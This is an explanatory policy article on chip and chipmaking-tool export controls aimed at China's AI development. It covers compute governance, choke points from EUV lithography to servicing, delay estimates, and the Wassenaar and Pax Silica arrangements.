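# Chip and component trade agreements that exclude particular countries: design, enforcement and record

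## Why do governments use trade in chips to shape who can build advanced AI?

In chip trade agreements that exclude particular countries, a group of governments share access to advanced semiconductors, the machines that make them and the raw materials they require, and withhold some or all of these from other states, chiefly China. Governments have long restricted trade in strategic goods, and these included chips well before the current wave of AI. AI has made the restrictions more important because the leading systems need vast processing power, specialised chips supply nearly all of it, and only a few countries can make those chips. A government that decides who may buy them has some influence over who can build the most capable AI, and when.

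This processing power is usually called compute. Developers use it first to train a model, when the model learns from data, and then to run the finished model, which they call inference. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips are enough to run it. Serving millions of users also takes many chips. So a country that is short of chips can still use a model it has obtained, but it will struggle to train a leading one or to offer one to a whole economy.

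### The argument for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through compute. It compares chips with the other things an AI developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern.

Large clusters of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and power lines. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. A published algorithm, by contrast, can spread anywhere at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are quantifiable, since inspectors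 can count them and measure their speed and memory, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Few firms make chips, which makes them easier to detect, withhold and count.

Access to chips matters largely because more compute has kept producing better AI models, so developers have kept paying for more. At the time of writing, the compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years.

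The same authors acknowledged that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. They also warned that cutting a country off gives its own chipmakers a stronger reason to grow. They expected compute to become "somewhat less governable" because each year developers would need less and cheaper compute for a given level of performance.

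Later work has mostly tried to establish how fast that is happening. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, reports that OpenAI's o1 model was probably GPT-4o with further training in reasoning, which perhaps took less than a tenth of the original training compute. The new model, which also spent more time on each question, scored 77% on a test of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, or adjusting a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the first training run. A shortage of chips would also do little to stop a rival from finding better methods of its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress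 dramatically.

These findings most weaken the case for laws that identify risky models by their training compute. How much they weaken the case for trade restrictions depends on what a government wants to prevent. If it wants to keep a fixed capability from a rival, restrictions do little more than delay the rival. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal access to new methods could train a model as capable as today's leading one in seven months to a little over two years.

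If the aim is to stay ahead, better methods are less of a threat to chip controls, because the leader can use them too. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* notes that for ten years AI training has become more compute-intensive even as algorithms have become more efficient, because companies buy more compute when it goes further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute, including many Chinese ones, could make up the difference. Copying published ideas helps both sides. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the laggard more and may reduce the compute it needs several-fold. The essay guesses, on evidence it calls limited, that this narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. That seems the fairest reading at present. Restricting compute is an unreliable way to deny a country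 a particular capability, but compute is still the largest single factor in who leads.

### How an AI chip is made

A chip is a piece of semiconductor, usually smaller than a postage stamp, that holds billions of components. Making one for AI involves a long chain of firms, and governments can restrict trade at any stage.

- Design software: engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation tools, which also check the design before anyone pays to produce it.
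- Fabrication: a factory known as a fab, or foundry when it works for outside customers, builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer.
- Chipmaking equipment and its parts: the fab's machines deposit thin films, etch them away and print the circuit pattern by lithography, using deep ultraviolet (DUV) or, for the finest patterns, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and they in turn need specialised optics, light sources and spare parts.
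- Memory: separate manufacturers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly.
- Packaging: another set of plants joins processor and memory in one unit and tests the result.
- Raw materials: the chain consumes very pure chemicals, gases such as helium, and metals such as gallium and germanium.
- Data centre: an operator links thousands of finished chips with fast networking and supplies them with power and cooling.

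No country covers every stage of the chip supply chain. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish think tank's study of the US-led declaration of that name, identifies more than 50 points in the chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. This concentration makes exclusion possible, but excluded states also hold some of these points.

### How an export control works

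An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The US system has shaped the trade in AI chips more than any other. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they are involved in.

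The exporter starts with the control list, a catalogue of sensitive items in which each entry has a code. In 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and the exporter looks up the destination in a chart with columns for each reason. An X in the cell means the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. Some entries, including several for advanced technology, have their own licence requirements outside the chart.

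Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on the policy officials follow when they review applications. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied a presumption of approval to certain data centres in most of the world, and a presumption of denial to China, Russia and North Korea. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless they see a special reason to grant it. The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, but both presumptions are standard tools. A government can open or close a market by switching between them, without changing the control list.

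Controls also apply to goods after they leave the country. A re-export, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, can need a US licence just as the original sale did. The United States also claims control over some goods that never passed through it. The foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that foreign firms make with US technology, software or equipment, and the de minimis rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content.

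For years a Chinese company could avoid much of the effect of US chip export controls by renting processing power over the internet from chips in another country. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) presented the change as bringing the limits on remote access into line with those on shipping the hardware.

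Limits also differ in whom they cover. An entity-based control applies only to named companies or facilities. The main American example is the Entity List, which BIS describes as a list of parties whose presence in a transaction can trigger a licence requirement. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this approach, and put the telecoms company Huawei on the list. The approach has the advantage of leaving trade with everyone else alone, but it can miss important companies that have not been listed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that Changxin Memory Technologies, a leader in China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was still unlisted in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking equipment.

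A country-wide control limits an item for every buyer in a country, so companies cannot avoid it by using a new subsidiary or an unlisted partner there. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes how the US extended such limits to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. But sellers lose harmless customers along with worrying ones.

When one country applies an export control alone, competitors in other countries can take over the sales its firms lose, which trade specialists call backfilling. Preventing this is the main reason to look for partners. A multilateral agreement is open to all states, or at least to any that meet its conditions, while a plurilateral agreement joins a chosen group, as Pax Silica does. The US control list uses digits in its codes to separate multilateral, plurilateral and unilateral entries. A chosen group can be limited to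 the states whose firms make the goods, and it can agree on a target country without that country taking part. However, any capable supplier outside the group can still sell to the target.

### Four aims

Governments give several reasons for restricting the chip trade, often in the same speech. They may want to deny a rival a capability, delay its development, secure their own supply, or gain leverage in negotiations. The measures look alike, but whether one has succeeded depends on which of these aims it was meant to serve.

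Denial is the most demanding aim. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the United States and a few democratic allies were the only producers of advanced chips and many of their inputs, so they could use export controls to prevent proliferation, as governments do with weapons technology. By this standard, a large shipment of smuggled chips and a competent Chinese fab both count as failures. Denial also gets harder every year as the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls.

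A government that wants to delay a rival can tolerate some leakage as long as it keeps its lead. The Congressional Research Service lists slowing China's development of competitive capabilities and sustaining the American lead among the purposes of US policy. The Elcano Royal Institute calls the result a "moving gap" and estimates that the margin Washington seeks has shrunk from four or five years at the start of the Biden administration to between six and 18 months.

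The value of a lead of that size depends on how AI will develop, which is disputed. *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published in December 2026, traces the American debate to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. A few months' lead could justify very costly controls if fully automating that work gives whoever does it first a decisive advantage, but it is worth much less if the effects arrive gradually. The company Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls expect a decisive advantage, while Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, expects gradual effects.

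A supply security policy succeeds if a country's own factories can keep producing when a supplier drops out, whether or not a rival's progress slows. Chip shortages during the pandemic hit many industries, and the US Congress responded in 2022 with more than $50 billion, according to GAO, for domestic research and manufacturing. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes the remaining risks: about 90% of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan, Chinese companies supply almost all gallium and germanium, and war in Iran halted production in Qatar, the source of 34% of the world's helium. Restrictions on a rival can make supply less secure if the rival responds by withholding minerals.

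To use a restriction as bargaining power, a government must be willing to lift it, and this is where bargaining conflicts most with denial. In May 2025 the US told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. The trade worked, but it gave people who thought the software too dangerous to sell no reason to change their minds. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials objected to negotiating over national security decisions. Huang's side of the debate favours a slower form of leverage, in which the US keeps selling chips to China so that it stays dependent on them. The Elcano Royal Institute doubts that this dependence would last, because Chinese developers already design systems to run on several makers' chips and can switch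 within months.

In December 2025 the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200, then one generation behind the leading chip, to selected Chinese customers. Whether the approval made sense depends on the aim of the controls. It undermined a policy of denying China advanced AI, but was defensible under a policy of delay, since newer chips were already on their way, and was what a policy of keeping China dependent on American chips called for. Rhodium Group estimates that if the US withdrew the H200 licences and firmly enforced its limits on smuggling and remote access, American compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, compared with six times otherwise. By 2030, the ratio under strict controls could be anywhere from five to 17, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. A fivefold lead would satisfy a government that wanted to stay ahead, but not one that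 wanted to deny China advanced AI.

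## Which parts of the chip supply chain can a coalition cut off?

Denial, delay and bargaining all require a choke point, meaning a good or service that the target needs and cannot soon get elsewhere. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives two conditions for a choke point. The threatening country must control a dominant share of the input in the targeted economy, and the target must have trouble finding alternatives. A fuller test for the chip supply chain has four parts.

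- Suppliers: the fewer companies make the item, the fewer a coalition has to persuade and watch.
- Location: every capable supplier must be inside the coalition, to prevent backfilling.
- Replacement: the target must need a long time to develop and mass-produce its own version.
- Use after sale: a control has more force if the supplier can still stop the item from working, or let it wear out, once the buyer has it.

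Whether a coalition can cut off part of the chip supply chain depends on more than market shares, the usual evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching suppliers, the buyer's inventories, the time needed to build new factories and the time a buyer spends testing a new supplier's product before relying on it.

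Market concentration shows how few companies a coalition's officials would have to deal with, but the target's position depends on whether anyone is left to sell to it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm sells everything. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms sell, scores 4,174, while advanced packaging, where the Taiwanese company TSMC has 90% of the market, scores 8,100. Yet a coalition of the United States, South Korea and Taiwan would cover all of the memory market and only about 90% of the packaging market.

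### The test in the MATCH bill

In April 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking tools into line with American ones. The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), defines a tool or component as a choke point if the United States can claim control over it and officials find that no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any others under a US arms embargo that the Secretary of State designates.

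An item would come off the list only if China could make tools of comparable quality in high volume. The bill leaves officials to decide what counts as "comparable" and "high volume", and requires them to repeat the review every year for five years.

This is narrower than the four-part test. It covers what countries of concern make now, but not how soon they might make something better. It also leaves out suppliers in third countries, because the bill relies on diplomacy, and then on US law, to bring them in. Some items are on the list regardless of what the review finds, including tools that already face a presumption of denial, so a control could outlast the choke point that justified it. The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026, and the Dutch government and the EU's trade commissioner had objected to it, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm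 jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

### The supply chain, stage by stage

Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a coalition of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The table below applies the four-part test to that group. Market shares are Akimitsu's figures for 2025, except the share for chipmaking tools. That figure comes from *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House official who wants stricter controls. Much of the evidence on replacement and servicing comes from ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which is more doubtful about what the controls can do.

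| Stage | Suppliers | All in the coalition? | Replacement in China | Can suppliers limit use after sale? | Strength as a choke point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Yes | 10–15 years, by ASML's estimate in 2024 | Hardly arises: the Dutch have withheld the machines since 2019 | Very strong |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Dutch and Japanese firms only | Yes | No comparable machine in volume | Partly, through servicing and parts | Strong for new machines, weaker for those already sold |
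| Etching and deposition tools | Five firms have 80–85% of all chipmaking tools | No, Chinese firms also make them | Quality near the frontier, volume too low | Partly, through servicing and parts | Moderate and falling |
| Tool components | Largest suppliers are American and Japanese | Mostly | Differs from part to part | Yes, for parts that wear out | Differs from part to part |
| Servicing and spare parts | Mainly the toolmakers | Mostly | Disputed | Yes | Potentially strong, untested |
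| Design software | Three firms, 74% | Mostly | Gradual | Partly, by withholding new versions | Moderate |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, 100% | Yes | Under way | No | Strong for now |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | Mostly | Depends on the method | No | Strong for the current method |
| Finished AI chips | One firm, 86%; Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge fabrication | No, Chinese firms make weaker ones | Partial substitutes already on sale | No | Strong at the top of the range |

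Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the clearest case of a technology that a coalition can cut off. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts and produces its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* used EUV as a leading example in an early argument for controlling chipmaking tools.

A coalition can only partly cut off China's access to immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water to get finer lines. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make them, but Chinese fabs already own many. With multi-patterning, which prints one layer in several passes, a fab can make more advanced chips on an older machine than a single pass would allow. McGuire says China could not make advanced chips without DUV machines.

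The evidence on China's etching and deposition tools conflicts. McGuire told Congress that American and allied firms had the whole market for the advanced versions, and that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. ChinaTalk puts the Chinese tools at or near the level that advanced production requires, though they may be slower and too few. Both accounts can be right, because sales lag behind technical ability and a fab is limited by its least advanced tool, which in China is the lithography machine. Under the MATCH bill's test, the low volume of Chinese tools would keep etching and deposition equipment on the list for now, but it looks likely to stop qualifying before lithography equipment does.

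Estimates vary for the coalition's share of tools as a whole. Akimitsu puts the top five firms' share at 70%, below McGuire's figure, while CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* puts the combined share of American, Dutch and Japanese firms at more than 90%.

Each component has to be judged separately. The bill names several for officials to examine, including optics, lasers, DUV light sources and electrostatic chucks, which use electric charge to hold a wafer flat while the machine works on it. According to McGuire, some parts in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced tools come only from American firms. But toolmakers often design a machine to take parts from several vendors, so an American ban on a part with a Japanese equivalent mostly moves the sale to Japan. The main vendors of DUV light sources are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk names a Chinese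 firm, Beijing RSLaser, as a possible substitute.

Design software is the least concentrated of the chipmaking stages that Akimitsu scores, with a market concentration score of 2,030. A customer may be able to keep using its existing copy, so suppliers' lasting influence comes from the new versions that new manufacturing processes require.

Memory, packaging and finished chips pass the test on suppliers but do badly on use after sale, because a chip in a data centre needs no visits from its maker. TSMC's 90% figure refers to CoWoS, its own packaging process, so it measures TSMC's control of the method in use today, and another firm might get a similar result by a different method. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that China's best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one. A buyer can make up for some of the gap by using more chips, if its suppliers can produce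 enough of them.

### Why servicing matters

An export ban doesn't affect the machines a fab already has, which can run for years with maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate tools, prevent faults and replace parts. The United States has barred its own citizens and companies from servicing tools at advanced Chinese fabs, but the Dutch and Japanese governments largely allow it. The MATCH bill would require a licence for servicing at these fabs, and defines servicing to include remote help, software updates, training and advice on maintenance.

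McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect advanced tools to stop working within a year if foreign toolmakers withdraw completely, but it doubts that the fabs would come to a halt. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their field engineers in China, and toolmakers commonly use local subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, many of these people could do the same work for the fabs at higher pay.

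Parts are a harder problem for China than labour. The excimer laser that supplies a DUV machine's light wears out, and an engineer has to replace it. It is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers under the bill if ASML could not service the machine. Unauthorised vendors already sell parts for chipmaking tools, and some of those parts are based on leaked designs.

A control on a part works only if a fab can't get the part at all. Making it more expensive or harder to get would achieve little. Akimitsu explains why for minerals, using a standard result from the economics of production. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. The same is true of spare parts. If a laser accounts for 1% of a fab's costs, a tenfold increase in its price raises total costs by 9%. A fab that earns well from scarce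 chips would pay a smuggler that much.

Advanced Chinese fabs kept running after American engineers left, but they still had Dutch and Japanese help, so this does not show what a full withdrawal would do. A full withdrawal seems more likely to reduce output and the share of usable chips than to stop production at once. Light sources and optics seem the most likely parts to run short.

### From chips to tools to components

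American controls have moved up the supply chain because restricting a product is pointless if the target can make it itself. When the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold China slightly slower ones that, in the Commerce Department's words, gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A year later, the government extended the controls to many more chips and chipmaking tools (CSIS, 2025). Officials restrict tools to keep the target from making good chips, and they must restrict components if it learns to build the tools. The case for starting with tools goes back to a series of articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan wrote at CSET in 2020. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* credits those articles with introducing the idea of choke points to this debate. Tools also account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced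 fab.

Controls further upstream affect more chips but are harder to target. With a control on chips, officials can set a performance limit that covers AI processors but not ordinary electronics, although designers can then make chips that fall just below it. A control on tools affects every chip the tools would have made, including those for cars and refrigerators. McGuire proposes banning exports to China of all tools that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the only size that advanced fabs use. Most fabs making chips at 90 nanometres or below also use that size, so the ban would slow China's growth in older chips too. McGuire counts this as a benefit, but for a government concerned only with AI it is a large additional cost. In 2024, the three leading American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion.

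Controls on components also affect China's own toolmakers. A ban on finished tools alone would help those companies by removing their foreign competitors. But components such as lasers, vacuum pumps and power supplies are harder to control than finished tools, because they have many other industrial uses and come from more companies in more countries. Chemicals are even harder to control. The STRIDE Act, another bill before Congress, would have the State Department seek common controls on photoresists (light-sensitive coatings), specialty gases and other materials, as Just Security explains.

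Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, calls controlling tools and subsystems a "jet-engine strategy" and warns that it could be costly. One cost falls on the controlling country's own firms. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes Chinese fabs "designing out" American tools and replacing them with Chinese and third-country ones, which leaves American toolmakers with less money for research. A coalition that included every rival supplier could prevent the switch to third-country tools, but not the switch to Chinese ones.

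### Weaponised interdependence

Before chips became the main example, Farrell and Newman (2019) set out a general theory of choke points in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that economic networks come to route most traffic through a few hubs. A bank, for example, gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use, so the largest system keeps attracting members. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them against other countries. A government with authority over a hub can observe what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

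A government needs both authority over the hub and laws and agencies that can make use of it. The United States and its European allies had both with SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. With the internet, the United States could collect information from its technology companies but lacked suitable institutions for making them cut other countries off. The oil market has too many sellers to have a hub.

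The theory fits chips imperfectly, because a fab that loses its supplier keeps its machines, whereas a bank that loses SWIFT loses the service immediately. Servicing is the part of the chip trade closest to Farrell and Newman's cases, because fabs need it continuously. It may also have a panopticon effect, since engineers who work inside a fab can learn what it is doing with its tools. A coalition that orders them out loses that source of information.

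Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model similar ideas in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Countries first decide how far to rely on foreign inputs and whether to subsidise their own. A dominant country then makes demands and threatens to withdraw its inputs. The target complies if doing so leaves it better off than losing access. The dominant country's power is therefore the difference between how well off the target is with the inputs and without them.

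That gap widens sharply as control approaches 100%. The model uses a common type of production function in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a buyer can swap one version of an input for another. When suppliers with a share s of the buyer's spending withdraw and other prices stay the same, the cost of the input rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)). If σ is 2, losing suppliers with 85% of the market multiplies the cost by nearly 7, and losing 95% multiplies it by 20. If σ is 5, the figures are only 1.6 and 2.1. Substitution is hard in the first months of a ban and easier once engineers have adapted, so the same market share gives less power over time. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) points out that the damage also depends on which other industries buy from the one that loses its input.

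By this reasoning, Chinese toolmakers' 14% share of their home market in 2023, a figure McGuire gives, was already enough to take the coalition out of the range where its power over tools in general would be greatest. The coalition was still in that range for advanced lithography, where Chinese firms sold almost nothing comparable.

### Does using a choke point destroy it?

Farrell and Newman observe that the more a powerful country exploits a network, the more reason others have to leave it. From the chip trade, they cite the American decision in 2018 to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Clayton and colleagues add that a rival supplier does most of its damage to the dominant country's power while growing from 1% of the market to 10%. They conclude that a dominant country may keep more power by credibly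 promising not to use all of it. A government that wants to deny China advanced AI can hardly make China that promise, but it could make it to third countries that fear becoming the next target.

There is some evidence that American chip controls have led Chinese firms to do more research and development at home. Clayton and colleagues found this by using language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, though such records are better evidence of effort than of results. CSIS goes further, saying the controls have "turbocharged" China's attempts to do without American tools.

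Supporters of controls reply that China was trying to make its own chips and tools long before the restrictions. McGuire also argues that advanced tools are far harder to copy than the solar panels and batteries in which Chinese firms came to lead. The two sides therefore disagree about how much the controls speed up the development of Chinese replacements. A government that wants to delay China can accept some speeding up if the ban still delays China overall.

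### Working out the delay

Suppose a coalition stops selling an item. The target has K spare units, needs N a year to keep expanding, and will have its own version in quantity R years after the cutoff. The spares last K/N years, so expansion stalls for R − K/N years, or not at all if they last until the replacement is ready.

According to McGuire, China bought 15 to 20 immersion DUV machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. Just Security attributes stockpiling to the delay between a 2023 agreement among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan and a Dutch rule of September 2024 that extended licensing to older models. If Chinese fabs needed 20 machines in 2024, they could set aside the other 70, enough for three and a half years at that rate.

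If a complete ban had begun in January 2025, the spare machines would last until mid-2028. If a comparable Chinese machine became available in quantity in January 2031, a date chosen only for illustration, expansion would stall for two and a half years. If the ban led Chinese engineers to finish a year early, the stall would last a year and a half.

The length of the delay depends heavily on how many machines the fabs need. If they had installed 45 of the 90 machines and continued to need 45 a year, the spares would have lasted only one year and the delay would be five years. Advance notice also shortens the delay. At the lower rate of use, one year of warning in which the target buys 90 machines reduces it by three and a half years.

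These calculations assume that the machines keep working. If the coalition also ended servicing and the machines failed within a year, Chinese fabs would lose existing production as well as growth for up to five years. If local engineers kept the machines running, the stall would still last two and a half years but would affect only growth.

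## What do the existing agreements commit their members to?

No existing agreement obliges governments to make their suppliers stop selling on the same day, although the calculation of delay assumed that every supplier would. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each then decides for itself which sales to license. Russia is a member and can block additions, so a smaller group of states have put matching entries on their national lists, mostly since 2024. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, covers the whole AI supply chain from minerals to data centres but creates no export controls.

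| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Parallel national lists | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 42 states, including Russia but not China, Israel, Singapore or Taiwan | No formal membership; participants include the US, Britain, Canada, Japan and EU states | 25 signatories by August 2026, including the EU |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Each government decides for itself after informal talks | None in the declaration; governments choose what to sign and join |
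| Obligations | A political commitment to control listed goods and report some licensing decisions | Only those in each state's own law | A political statement of shared aims |
| Way of excluding | Each state refuses licences as it sees fit | The same, with shared technical thresholds | Preference for "trusted" suppliers and partners |
| Enforcement | National law | National law; the US rewards matching controls with a licence exception | None; members hope for investment and easier access to US technology |

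### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Wassenaar began in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the Western committee that had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Russia was a founding member, and the founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. The arrangement is meant to prevent weapons build-ups that could destabilise a region.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A government that wants to add a chipmaking tool proposes a technical description. Experts from the member states discuss it during the year, and the annual plenary, usually in December, adopts it only if no member objects. Members then write the new entry into their national laws. The arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna but no inspectors or court.

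A listed item should need a licence, but each government decides whether to grant one. The Netherlands could block the sale of a machine to a Chinese fab while Japan approved a similar sale, and neither would be breaking the rules. Members must tell one another about certain decisions. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a government that approves a sale must report it within 60 days if another member refused an essentially identical one in the previous three years. Other members can therefore see some backfilling, but they can't stop it.

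In December 2021 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, agreed by consensus to control design software for gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced chips use. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine two months later, many members were trying to cut Russia off from chips, but Russia could still veto additions to their shared control list. In 2024, several governments acted outside Wassenaar to control the know-how for manufacturing these transistors.

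### The parallel national lists

These governments kept Wassenaar's method of shared technical descriptions and left out the members that might object. They published no treaty, but their rules are too similar to be a coincidence. For example, Britain, Canada, France and Spain all control quantum computers starting at 34 qubits (the basic units of such a machine) with a sufficiently low error rate. The group also controls certain electronics that work at very low temperatures and microscopes for imaging chips.

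In September 2024 the US Commerce Department put items like these on its own control list and required a licence to send them almost anywhere, including to allies. At the same time it created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets American exporters ship an item without a licence to any country the department judges to have adopted an equivalent control. The exception applies item by item, so companies in a country that controls quantum computers but not transistor know-how can buy only the computers from the United States without a licence.

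This reward is modest, because US officials would usually approve sales to close allies anyway. It mainly saves companies time and paperwork. The department's policy is to refuse sales to China.

The parallel lists avoid Russia's veto, but each government can still license as generously as it likes and can repeal its controls without breaking any agreement. The controls are somewhat more secure in the EU, where the European Commission added many of the items in September 2025 to the control list that applies in all 27 member states. The change took effect that November, though national authorities still decide on individual licences.

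### What the Pax Silica Declaration contains

A government could sign the declaration that launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 without changing any of its laws. The declaration is about a page long, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints it in full. Most of the declaration's sentences begin with verbs such as "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". In the firmest language, signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology and intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against other countries' non-market practices.

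The closest the declaration comes to an export control is a sentence in which the signatories acknowledge the value of working together when they enforce their "respective policies" for keeping sensitive technology and vital infrastructure safe from "countries or entities of concern". The word "respective" leaves each government with its own policies, and the text never uses the term "export control". Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, files the declaration under export licensing requirements, although the declaration does not require a licence for anything.

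The text also doesn't name a country of concern or explain how to identify one, whereas the MATCH bill names four. Its references to "state-backed overcapacity" and dumping point towards China, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes reducing dependence on China as a goal of the initiative. Because the text names no country, a government that trades heavily with China can sign without calling China a threat, and two signatories can disagree about which countries are of concern.

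The declaration is most direct about what members should buy. Members seek to build "only trusted information networks", including fibre-optic cables and data centres, free from the control of countries of concern. A Chinese telecoms company could lose orders under that policy, but it would not stop a Chinese fab from buying a lithography machine.

Signatories can expect some help in return. The State Department has piloted a "concierge" service that speeds up allied governments' purchases of American AI chips. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* contrasts Pax Silica with the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in a middle tier with limited access. All three objected to that rule and have joined Pax Silica. Their own companies may gain less, since non-American firms appear ineligible for a related US programme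 that promotes exports of complete AI systems.

### Who has signed

Published counts of Pax Silica's members conflict, mostly because some include governments that attended a summit or signed a different document. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. NE Global adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, while Bean, in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, adds only the Netherlands. Both countries took part in the launch. But when Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, MeriTalk reported that it was the eighth country to sign and named neither the Netherlands nor the Emirates among the earlier signatories, which supports ITIF's count.

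The Atlantic Council says there were 11 members at launch, but this seems to be the total a few months later. It discusses the original seven plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and Sweden. India joined in February, according to The Week's *US to allocate USD 250 million for Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Norway became the fifteenth member on 6 May, according to Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026).

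The State Department announced ten new signatories at a second summit on 25 June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That brought the total to 25, the same figure ITIF gives for August. Jewish Insider counted nine newcomers. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the think tank ORF America, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The figures agree if the newcomers were nine countries and the EU, and if Taiwan, which has not signed, is left out. Many reports also mention 35 countries, the number that signed a separate statement at the June summit favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

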